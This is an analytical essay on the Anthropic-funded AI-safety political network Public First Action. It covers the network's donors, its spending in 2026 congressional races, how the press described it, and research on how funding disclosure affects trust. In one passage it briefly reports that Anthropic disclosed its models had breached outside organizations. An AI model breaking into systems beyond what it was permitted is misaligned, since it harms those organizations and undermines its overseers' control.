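Secrecy makes the group's reputation problem worse. Citation Needed describes the Public First network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, although by the network's own numbers the company never supplied as much as half of its income. The description is understandable, since Anthropic is the only large donor anybody can name. Identifying the people who gave the other $60 million or more might be embarrassing for Public First Action, but it would let reporters describe the full range of donors instead of a single company.

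### Rules about lab money

A group that wants to avoid lab money has to decide what that includes. The narrowest rule would bar gifts from AI companies. It would have cost Public First Action $40 million, none of which it could spend on elections. A stricter rule would also bar gifts from the companies' employees, who gave most of the individual donations to the network's lead super PAC. The strictest would also bar gifts from the companies' investors, including Moskovitz. Townhall puts his spending on AI safety advocacy at more than $1 billion, so a large part of the field would have to find new funders.

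Critics don't always notice which funding a group refuses. METR, the evaluation group that David Sacks attacked in September, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. A rule about corporate payments doesn't address Sacks's complaint, which was about METR's ties to people.

On the day Anthropic announced its first donation, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told employees that the company would not make similar gifts. Gold's (2026) CNN article, *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, reported that OpenAI doesn't give to political action committees or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wants to keep control of its political spending. Lehane also said that the issue should transcend partisan politics.

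If a company loses control of money it gives to an outside group, as Lehane suggested, then the group has some freedom from the company, which helps Public First Action's case a little. But a donor can still influence a group through the prospect of another gift, and Anthropic has given to Public First Action twice.

OpenAI itself has abstained from giving, but its president gave personally to Leading the Future, and newspapers call it OpenAI's network. If Anthropic had kept its $40 million while Dario Amodei and his staff went on giving millions to the Public First super PAC, the press would probably have linked the company to that group too. To stay separate from a political group, a company would need its executives to stay out as well, which no employer can easily require.

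### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC launched in June 2026, comes closest to an alternative to lab-funded advocacy. Its founders, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, are Democratic operatives backed by tech workers and labor unions. *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* (2026) reports that the group presents itself as a populist movement running on small donations. It supports strong safety rules and workers' rights, and opposes what it sees as an attempt by AI billionaires to buy elections. Thomas says it has no large corporate donors.

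The alternative group says it takes no corporate money from AI labs, but some of its donors work or used to work at one. They include Gabriel Wu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, several other OpenAI employees, and a former research manager, David Farhi.

Gifts from OpenAI employees to oppose a network funded by the company's president raise less suspicion than gifts from Anthropic's staff to Public First. An Anthropic employee who supports regulation shares her company's position, so outsiders can't easily tell whether she is acting on her conscience or in her employer's interest. An OpenAI employee who donates to oppose that network has more to lose, and her donation looks like dissent, although OpenAI lets employees donate as they wish.

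The group is also much smaller. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) described it as a $5 million super PAC at its launch, but less than two weeks later, at the end of June, the group reported nearly $400,000 in the bank. It supported Bores, whose primary was that month, so it may have spent some of the difference. The $5 million could also include pledges or money the founders still hoped to raise.

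If the larger figure of $5 million is accurate, Guardrails Alliance had a sixteenth of what Public First Action had raised by then. This comparison overstates Public First Action's advantage in elections, because it can't spend most of its money on them. Guardrails Alliance's $5 million is about a fifth of the $24.3 million that Public First Action passed to its super PACs by the end of September. With that much money, a group without a rich backer can help in a few races, but it can't promise to defend every legislator who sponsors an AI bill.

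Guardrails Alliance has avoided a reputation for serving AI labs but acquired a partisan one. Thomas told the New York Times that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector." A Republican legislator can't easily accept help from a group that describes the president this way, whereas Public First has a Republican co-founder and a Republican arm. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the group was going after candidates of both parties in competitive districts. It is therefore tougher on Democrats than its origins might suggest, but it doesn't defend Republicans who favor regulation.

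Guardrails Alliance shows that people will fund AI safety politics without a company taking the lead, but not yet that they will give enough to replace a company's money. The reformers would still object if it grew by replacing Anthropic with a few very rich individuals.

### Criticizing the donor

Funding rules let outsiders see where a group's money comes from, but what the group says when its donor misbehaves would be better evidence of its independence. Public First Action, which received gifts from Anthropic in February and July 2026, had an occasion to speak up in each of those months. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and in July, it disclosed that its models had breached outside organizations.

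Both events are directly relevant to what Public First Action campaigns for. The standard argument for putting a company's promise into law is that the company can otherwise withdraw it, and a model breaking into other people's systems is the kind of incident that the group wants developers to report. The group could have used either event to argue for regulation, even if doing so annoyed Anthropic.

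A fair test would compare Public First Action's statements on these events with those of similar groups that take no lab money, and with its own statements on similar failures at OpenAI. A group that condemns one company and excuses the other has a problem, even if its ads name neither. The comparison has to cover press releases, newsletters, social media posts and testimony. News coverage of the donations is a poor substitute because it mostly quotes what the group says about its opponents.

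The New Republic's article illustrates the danger of relying on press quotes. It opened with alarming news from Anthropic, including Coxon's resignation, but quoted Rivera-Rodriguez only on billionaires. The reporter was writing about money in politics and may never have asked him about Anthropic, or may have cut his answer, so the article doesn't show that he avoided the subject.

Interpreting even a complete record of a group's silence would require knowing how often it usually comments on controversies at AI companies. A group that comments on only one in ten because it spends its time on elections would say nothing about two particular controversies 81 percent of the time, whoever funded it. A group that usually comments on nine in ten would miss both only 1 percent of the time, so its silence would be much more suspicious.

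Silence also can't show whether a donor asked a group to keep quiet or its staff did so unprompted because they worried about the next gift. The answer would matter for assigning blame, but it makes little difference to the group's actual independence, because in both cases the money would have changed what the group was willing to say.

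## What the money did in the 2026 elections

Public First's founders said they would stand behind officials who supported AI safeguards. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates their network backed in 2026 won seats. But the network spent more than half of its reported election money on Alex Bores, who lost, and the November results reflected a national swing to the Democrats that neither AI network caused.

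### North Carolina's 4th district

Representative Valerie Foushee faced a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, in the March Democratic primary. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, spent more than $1.6 million supporting Foushee. Most of the ads probably ran in the last two weeks, because Public First Action had sent its super PACs only $50,000 before February 17. Leading the Future apparently stayed out of the race.

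Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Foushee led by a little more than 1,000 votes, with a recount to come, and that the money "likely helped." She later won the nomination. About 500 voters switching sides would have erased a 1,000-vote lead, so the ads could have decided the race by winning over one voter for every $3,200 spent.

In a race this close, the network's money could have been decisive, but so could incumbency, a good endorsement or anything else that helped Foushee. Still, of the races described here, this is the one where the money most plausibly changed who went to Congress.

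The benefit to AI safety is less clear. Foushee co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, and after the November election she promised to regulate chatbots and demand transparency from AI developers, according to NDTV Profit. But a progressive challenger was also unlikely to side with the AI industry, so the money may only have secured one vote for regulation in place of another. The better argument for helping Foushee is that a member who already works on AI can do more in the next Congress than a newcomer.

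Helping Foushee also damaged the funders' standing on the left. The Nation (2026) complained in July that groups funded by the AI industry, the crypto industry and donors to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had repeatedly helped centrists against "progressive insurgents". Foushee's primary fits that description. Allam's supporters had little reason to care that this AI money came from people who wanted more regulation.

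### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, when he was one of many Democrats running for an open seat in Manhattan. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" and that the attack gave his campaign "a nice boost." Bores told Weigel that his attackers "sound terrified" that he would stand up to them.

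By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him. A week after Anthropic announced its gift, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC had since spent its first $450,000 supporting him.

Leading the Future, which was funded by technology billionaires, ran ads that portrayed Bores as untrustworthy and tied him to other technology billionaires. These included Sam Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder convicted of fraud, whose super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022. According to the Los Angeles Times, one ad included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?"

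Most ads from both networks avoided the topic of AI, but the Public First network made it the main reason to vote for Bores. One of its ads described him as a computer engineer who "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote the RAISE Act to hold large technology companies accountable.

Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups. Citation Needed lists $8.2 million from Leading the Future against Bores and $13.2 million from the Public First network for him, both from FEC records. NDTV Profit puts Public First's support at $15 million, which may include spending that doesn't appear in those records. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million for all the super PACs on Bores's side, about $4 million more than NDTV Profit's figure for Public First, which is roughly what Dream NYC and You Can Push Back spent.

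Micah Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. The remark is the clearest example of an opponent using the Anthropic link. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law as Bores, so he could promise regulation while rejecting both companies. But he made the remark after winning, so it isn't evidence that the link lost Bores votes.

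Bores lost with more than twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him. The support may still have won him votes, since Rogelberg reported that Lasher had been the favorite, and Lasher also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg. Bores rose from the middle of a crowded field to second place. The publicity from Leading the Future's attack and the ads supporting him could each have helped, but the result doesn't show how much either contributed. Public First's ads can't explain the early part of his rise, because Weigel described it three months before the network started spending.

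Public First had wanted to be able to say it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion," Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg, but it did not elect one.

### Ohio's 7th district

The Public First network helped both candidates in the Ohio race between Max Miller, a Republican congressman, and Brian Poindexter, a Democratic city councilman and union ironworker. Houghtaling (2026) reported in *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race* that the network spent $512,000 supporting Poindexter before the May primary. It later included Miller in its $15 million conservative campaign. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) described the campaign as supporting a dozen Republican members of Congress, which would be $1.25 million each if the money were divided equally.

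Critics thought the network was buying goodwill from whoever won. The network could reasonably reply that it wanted an ally in the seat, from either party. Supporting Miller in July fit that aim, because forecasters still expected him to win easily. The earlier spending on Poindexter is harder to explain, since the Democratic nominee in a safe Republican seat would normally lose and never vote on an AI bill.

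The race then changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Over the summer, news outlets reported allegations, which Miller denied, that he had abused his ex-wife and young daughter. According to CBS News' *Embattled GOP Rep. Max Miller loses reelection in Ohio*, the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, moved the race from solid Republican to toss-up in August. Poindexter raised $2.4 million in the third quarter, while Miller raised $145,000 and lent his campaign $1 million.

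Poindexter campaigned on the cost of living and used the allegations in his ads. Mother Jones' *Embattled Rep. Max Miller concedes in Ohio* (2026) describes an undecided voter who needed to hear only the name of Poindexter's opponent to decide. Poindexter won by about 55 percent to 45 in a district that Trump had carried by 11 points in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Max Miller Loses Ohio Seat Trump Won by 11 Points*.

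AI money probably had little to do with that margin. It may have mattered more in May, when Poindexter won an eight-way Democratic primary with about 37 percent of the vote. Voters in a primary that crowded know little about most candidates, so $512,000 in advertising could make one of them much better known.

Brian Poindexter had half a million dollars of support from a network best known for its Anthropic money. WVXU's *Democrat Brian Poindexter declares victory for Ohio's 7th Congressional District* (2026) reported that he told supporters on election night, "We beat the corporate PACs." A super PAC isn't legally a corporate PAC, but the boast is still strange from a candidate with that backing. The association doesn't seem to have hurt him.

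### How the network chose its candidates

Public First's best-known candidates (Bores, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California) had all written state AI laws, so they don't fit the complaint by some critics on the left that the group backed incumbents with thin records on AI. Rutinel and Wiener won House seats. The network gave $3 million to a separate committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

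Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, is a more debatable choice. The network spent almost $1 million supporting her in a primary and told the Los Angeles Times that she had "worked the issue" of AI regulation. She had introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear-related risks. But she and her opponent, Phil Lyman, had similar concerns about the data center that was the subject of Utah's main AI dispute at the time.

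Lyman suspected a more personal reason, since Maloy had succeeded Chris Stewart, one of Public First's founders, in Congress. "It makes you wonder if he's still really controlling that seat," Lyman said. The network may have valued her work on AI and also known her through Stewart, but a group that says it chooses candidates for their policies should expect to be asked about that connection.

The spending also favored Republicans more than the attention on Bores suggests. Citation Needed's tracker counted $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Without the $13.2 million for Bores, the Democratic total falls to $2.4 million. Adding the $3 million for Wiener brings the two parties' totals close to even, and adding the $15 million conservative campaign puts the Republican total ahead again.

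A group that wants a federal law has a good reason to support Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and a president can veto them. But progressives who want AI regulation also care about other issues, and they see a supposed ally paying to keep their opponents in office.

Some of the Republican spending achieved very little. In Florida's 25th district, the network spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer and $740,000 opposing another Republican, Daniel Franzese, about as much in total as it spent on Foushee. Singer won the nomination but lost in November to Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported.

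Public First and Leading the Future both supported Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Public First ran ads citing his apparent opposition to federal preemption, according to Arizona Capitol Times, while Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for him. Donalds disagreed with Leading the Future on its main issue, coming out in favor of state AI rules that its donors opposed.

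Carson told CNBC in July that Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. The network ended up spending on 17 congressional candidates, although his figure may also have included state races and issue ads.

### Spending totals and FEC records

FEC records show much less than the $63 million that Public First counts, because they cover only spending that openly supports or opposes federal candidates. Jobs and Democracy PAC's $18.49 million and the $7.88 million that Transformer lists for Defending Our Values totaled about $26.4 million by December 1.

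| | Public First network | Leading the Future network |
|---|---|---|
| Total reported after the election | more than $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Spending on federal candidates in FEC records | about $26.4 million | about $37.3 million |
| Part of that spent on primaries | about $23.3 million | about $27.4 million |
| Largest race | Bores, $13.2 million for | Bores, $8.2 million against |
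| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |

The FEC figures from three sources are consistent. Sledge found that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries. UA.News puts Leading the Future's part at $27.38 million, which leaves $23.3 million for Public First. Citation Needed's tracker shows the same amount for Public First in October.

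The records therefore leave nearly $37 million of Public First's $63 million unexplained. The conservative campaign could account for $15 million if the group spent all of it, and the gift to the pro-Wiener committee for another $3 million. That would leave almost $19 million for ads in state races, issue ads, staff and other costs. Some of that money may have helped candidates, but the FEC does not list it as spending on them.

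Leading the Future has a smaller gap of about $17 million, which includes the $2 million for Donalds and perhaps its nonprofit's issue ads. Public First spent $9 million more than Leading the Future according to the totals reported after the election, but about $11 million less according to FEC records. The FEC comparison is better for judging direct election spending because both networks had to report that spending under the same rules.

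*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a larger total of $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks account for about $64 million of that, so roughly $15 million came from other groups.

### Why the win rates don't compare

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent, according to NDTV Profit. Two of Leading the Future's races, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, were still uncalled when that count was published, so the group's final rate would be between 85 and 90 percent.

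Much of the difference comes from the seats the networks chose. In the spring, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Leading the Future was spending $1.5 million on three Republicans in reliably Republican districts, two of whom President Trump had already endorsed. A group that backs the likely primary winner in a safe seat can usually claim a win in November, whether or not its ads affected the result.

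A network that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 percent chance should expect about 43 winners even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future probably backed a different mix of seats, but the example shows why 41 winners out of 48 isn't impressive by itself.

Public First's record would also be hard to distinguish from luck. If its candidates had each had an even chance of winning, its 17 races would have produced 8.5 winners on average, and often anywhere from six to 11. About 13 would have had to win before luck became an unlikely explanation. The odds weren't even in every race, but 17 results are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect.

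Both networks did better in the primaries. CNBC reported in July that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to compete. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These records also depend on which candidates the groups chose to back. Kovacevich says AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who rarely lose.

Claims about particular states also depend on which races people count. Leading the Future claimed victories in Illinois, where it spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary. But Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries "lost often" in the state's primaries. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in Illinois was $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost his primary.

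### Leading the Future's lost donors and candidates

Leading the Future's worst setback of the summer came from one of its own donors. Greg Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, according to NDTV Profit. The Daily Caller News Foundation dates the withdrawal to September. The $25 million was almost as much as the Public First network's total reported spending on federal candidates.

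The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again. He had given only $500,000, so his departure affected the group's claim to be bipartisan more than its budget. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First can claim some credit for this, but it's hard to say how much. Its ads helped turn the Bores race into a national story, which may have made OpenAI's employees angrier. But they were objecting to Leading the Future's attack on Bores, and might have done so even if nobody had spent money defending him.

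In November, Leading the Future's candidate lost the general election race on which it had spent the most. Its committees had spent $5.2 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to Citation Needed, though news reports soon after the vote put the figure between $4.1 million and $4.8 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline." Graham won 46.5 percent of the vote in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

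Two other Republicans the group supported in competitive races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost after it spent more than $500,000 on each. The group finished with just over $20 million, a balance that Brockman's gift could have more than doubled, and said it would spend again in 2028.

### The Democratic wave and the data centers

The simplest explanation for these losses is that it was a terrible year for Republicans. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took seats that had looked safe. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reported that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who still lost nearly every statewide race. Given those results, $5 million was unlikely to save Graham.

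The wave defeated Republicans on both sides of the AI dispute. Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Public First therefore can't treat Leading the Future's Republican losses as proof that voters punished opponents of regulation.

Anger over data centers is the main rival explanation, and not all the evidence for it comes from Democratic victories. Voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, where they weren't choosing between parties. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In a separate exit poll result, 56 percent called AI and data centers at least a major factor in their vote, which suggests the issue had grown since the spring.

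In June, Rogelberg cited research by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th among 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's. Voters may have come to care much more by November. The 56 percent figure may also be high because people tend to rate a subject as more important when asked about it directly than when ranking it against issues like prices or health care.

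Carson told Politico that Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you." He may be right, but the public's anger does not show that voters adopted the views of his network, Public First, since the group's reported aims don't mention data centers.

Both networks spent little in the races where the anger was likely to matter most. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In most of the seats that decided control of Congress, the candidates who won by criticizing technology companies had little help from AI safety money.

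Guardrails Alliance, the smaller super PAC that refuses corporate money from AI labs, was more willing to attack. It spent more than $1 million against Flint, who lost, although the Democratic wave could explain that result. It also spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, the fellow Democrat who beat him. A swing between the parties can't explain his loss, though local issues might. This is only one result, but it suggests that a group can threaten an incumbent without a lab's money.

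Researchers could learn more by comparing vote shares than by counting winners. They could match each candidate a network supported with similar candidates in districts that voted the same way in 2024, and see which group won larger shares of the vote. They would still have to allow for the networks choosing candidates who were already doing well. The comparison would be most useful for the primaries, where both networks spent most of their money and party loyalty doesn't decide the result.

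The money's effect on Congress may also differ from its effect on elections. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's largest beneficiaries, said after winning that he wanted "federal guardrails" for AI. In a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than "pro-AI spending." If he is right, public anger now gives legislators much of the protection that Public First intended its spending to provide.

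The Anthropic link did not clearly decide any of these races. It gave Lasher a good line, added to progressives' resentment over races like Foushee's, and led reporters to ask what the network wanted in Ohio. Poindexter and Foushee both won anyway. But most voters probably never learned who had paid for the ads, so these results can't show how they would have reacted to knowing.

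## How funding affects trust in the message

Ads from the Public First network name the super PAC that bought them but not its donors. Voters who connected the network with Anthropic mostly learned of the link from the news or from an opponent. The restriction on Anthropic's gifts could protect the network's reputation only if reporters changed how they described the network after the restriction became public in April 2026, and most did not.

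The harm this did to the network is harder to estimate. Researchers have run many experiments on how people react when they learn who paid for a message, but the best-known ones don't include a company that pays for a campaign to have itself regulated.

### How reporters described the network

Before April, reporters generally believed that Anthropic was paying for election work. On the day of the first gift, Rozen (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* that the company would "spend $20 million to back U.S. political candidates." Rozen attributed this to Anthropic's statement, but the statement had described a nonprofit that would educate the public.

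Bloomberg made the same assumption in a report the same day, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted. A week later, Bloomberg Government described the network's Democratic arm as "backed by Anthropic." A New York Times headline from that month, listed in the encyclopedia article *Public First Action*, began "Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group." Axios was more careful in its headline, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), which remained accurate after the restriction became public.

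By July, Reuters was calling Public First Action "a lobbying organization" and quoting the restriction in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. NPR's less careful report, carried by KERA News as *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), described Anthropic as "backing super PACs" that defended Alex Bores. The table compares one report from each of ten news organizations, all published after the restriction became public.

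| Report | Date in 2026 | Description of the network or Anthropic's role | Mentions the restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | June 21 | "a super PAC backed by Anthropic" | No |
| KERA News (NPR) | June 22, updated August 24 | Anthropic "is backing super PACs" | No |
| Rogelberg (Fortune) | June 26 | "Public First Action backed by Anthropic" | No |
| Axios | June 30 | "an AI safeguards advocacy group with various PACs" | No |
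| CNBC | July 9 | "a nonprofit organization with several PACs" | Yes |
| Reuters | July 22 | "a lobbying organization that supports AI regulation" | Yes |
| Scripps News | after the July gift | an "A.I.-aligned super PAC" | No |
| Sledge (The Intercept) | October 29 | a super PAC network whose donors include Dario Amodei | Yes |
| Miller and colleagues (Politico) | early November | "tied to rival AI lab Anthropic" | No |
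| NDTV Profit (Bloomberg) | November 7 | "backed in part by Anthropic PBC" | No |

All ten reports named Anthropic, but only three mentioned the restriction. Anthropic published the restriction on its website on July 21. One of the five reports that first appeared before then mentioned it, as did two of the five that came later. Ten articles are too few to show a trend, and other articles from the same newsrooms may have mentioned the restriction, but leaving it out was clearly common.

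Even accurate reports about Anthropic's gift could mislead readers. CNBC explained that the gift was not for political purposes, but also wrote that "the companies — through their PACs" were preparing to shape the first national AI law. Sledge explained the same restriction, but in an article whose headline said AI had tried to buy the midterms.

Rogelberg wrote that the "two AI companies" had just spent $27 million on the Manhattan primary, although OpenAI had given nothing and Anthropic's donation was restricted. This suggests that more careful legal terms would not have helped Anthropic much.

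Reporters had some reason to link each network to a lab. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Molly White told NPR that the networks' hostility "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two labs. Amodei and his staff had also given the Public First network money that it could spend on elections, so "funded by Anthropic employees" would have been accurate for part of its money. The shorter phrase "backed by Anthropic" does not distinguish the company from its employees, though few readers would notice the difference.

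Some reports treated Public First as part of the industry it wants to regulate. Miller and colleagues listed the network's successful candidates among Silicon Valley's "wins" on election night. Bloomberg, in the report carried by NDTV Profit, called both networks "unabashed promoters of AI." This portrayal could hurt safety advocates more than the link to Anthropic, because readers might conclude that the two sides want roughly the same thing.

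NPR ends its report by naming Anthropic as one of its financial supporters, so readers can judge whether that affected the coverage. Public First Action doesn't name most of its donors, so voters can't make a similar judgment about its message.

### Ads from groups that nobody has heard of

In *It's All in the Name*, Weber, Dunaway and Johnson (2012) showed people the same political ads with different sponsors. The ads were more persuasive when they came from an unknown group than from a candidate or a well-known interest group, because viewers found the unknown group more credible. Names like Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values should have this advantage, as should Leading the Future's Think Big and American Mission. The Los Angeles Times called the names "nondescript."

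In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) tested whether information about an outside group's donors changes how people respond to its attack ad. People who received the donor information were more supportive of the attacked candidate than those who saw only the ad, which suggests that they discounted the ad. The size of the effect depended partly on how the researchers presented the information.

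In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) similarly found that an attack by an unknown group worked better than the same attack by a candidate, but the advantage disappeared when viewers learned who the donors were. Groups with many small donors did no better than groups with a few large ones. If viewers react the same way to ads about AI, Guardrails Alliance may get little credit for its small donations.

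These results suggest that Public First's ads would be somewhat less persuasive if viewers knew about Anthropic's funding. But the experiments used attack ads, and the network mostly ran ads supporting candidates. Viewers in an experiment also get the donor information around the time they see the ad. A voter in Utah might see an ad for Celeste Maloy in May, read about Anthropic in July, and never connect the two.

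Other research suggests that political ads have small effects to begin with, which limits how much distrust of a funder can reduce them. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved viewers' opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their vote by 0.7 percentage points. Who sponsored the ad made little difference.

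If an ad wins over seven voters in a thousand, the candidate loses at most those seven when viewers ignore the ad because of its donor, unless the donor's name turns people against the candidate. But almost everyone already had an opinion of the candidates in 2016. Ads probably matter more in a crowded primary for an open seat, like the one Bores lost, and information about donors may matter more there too.

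Voters may also learn less from donor information than reformers hope. Primo (2013), in *Information at the Margin*, asked people in Florida about a ballot measure and gave some of them news articles about who was funding each side. The articles barely helped them identify where interest groups stood. The Institute for Justice, a legal group that opposes many disclosure rules, published an earlier version of the study, which is a reason to read it carefully but doesn't make the result wrong. Voters may learn more from disclosure about an unfamiliar group with a bland name than about a ballot measure they can already read about.

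### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Anthropic's supporters would expect its money to help the message, because the company is asking for rules that it would have to follow. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) gave an early demonstration that people are more persuasive when they argue against their own interests. A convicted criminal persuaded hardly any of the students who read his arguments for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones.

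*Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) used an example closer to AI regulation, in which a speaker took the environmental side in a dispute over whether a company was polluting a river. He was more persuasive when listeners had reason to expect him to side with business, either because of his background or because he was addressing a business audience. Listeners seem to have reasoned that only strong evidence would lead him to take the environmental side.

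In these experiments the speaker's interests were obvious, but people disagree about what Anthropic's interests are. Listeners who have heard Anthropic accused of seeking regulatory capture may expect it to support regulation, in which case its support should not surprise or persuade them.

The effect also requires the audience to know who is speaking, so it should help Anthropic's lobbyists more than Public First's ads. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to figures KERA News cites from Issue One, a group that seeks to reduce the influence of money in politics.

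Marketing research comes closer to Anthropic's situation, because it covers companies that support causes connected to the harm they may do. *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) reports three experiments. CSR activities improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, had no effect when the motives were unclear, and hurt its image when the motives seemed insincere.

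People were most suspicious when the cause was obviously connected to the company's business, as when a tobacco company pays for cancer research, and especially when they learned of the support from the company itself. The company could avoid the damage by spending more on the cause than on advertising its support.

Anthropic does well on that last point, because its announcements were blog posts, which cost almost nothing next to $40 million. But an AI company that funds a campaign about AI regulation has a very obvious connection to the cause. The experiments therefore suggest that people would be suspicious, though less so if they learned about the gift from a source they trust.

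In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?*, Forehand and Grier (2003) found that people became skeptical when a company clearly stood to benefit from a good cause but claimed to be acting only for the public. People were less skeptical when the company admitted that it would benefit too. In February 2026, Anthropic denied that the policies it supported were for its own benefit. It might have earned more trust by conceding that chip export controls would help its business and explaining why it thought the country needed them anyway.

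### Discounting industry-funded research

Research on doctors shows that naming an industry funder can lower trust in a study even when the work is good. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American internists summaries of invented drug trials. The trials varied in quality, and the summaries named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no one as the funder. They received 269 responses.

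Doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had (odds ratio 0.52). If half the doctors were willing to prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34 percent would be willing after an identical company-funded one. The doctors discounted company-funded trials even when the trials were rigorous.

Doctors had reason to be cautious about company-funded studies. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed many earlier comparisons and found that these studies were about 27 percent more likely than others to report favorable results. In medicine, then, funding predicts both what researchers report and how much readers believe them, but readers who distrust every company-funded trial equally will reject some good evidence.

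A legislator might similarly discount Public First Action's factual claims because Anthropic funds the group. If she takes 34 percent of them seriously instead of 50 percent, she will ignore some accurate warnings. The analogy is limited, though, because doctors expect a drug company's trial to favor its drug, while people may disagree about whether AI safety rules favor Anthropic.

More donors may not solve the problem. In *Perceived Conflict of Interest in Health Science Partnerships*, Besley and colleagues (2017) asked people about research on genetically modified foods and trans fats by scientists from different combinations of a university, a government agency, a nonprofit and a large food company. People trusted the research less whenever the company took part, and adding other partners did little to restore their trust. Similarly, publishing a list of Public First Action's other donors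 would correct the impression that Anthropic supplied most of its money, but might not make people trust the group much more.

Hiding a funder is riskier than naming one. In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, Pfau and colleagues (2007) tested messages from groups whose public-spirited names concealed the companies behind them. The messages worked as long as people didn't know about the companies, but exposing the companies made people think worse of them. Anthropic announced its gifts, so this risk applies mainly to Public First Action's unnamed donors. It would also partly apply to the two months when Anthropic let the press misdescribe its first gift.

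### Polls on AI companies

Americans don't trust AI companies much. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 31 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21 percent two years earlier. Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57 percent of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

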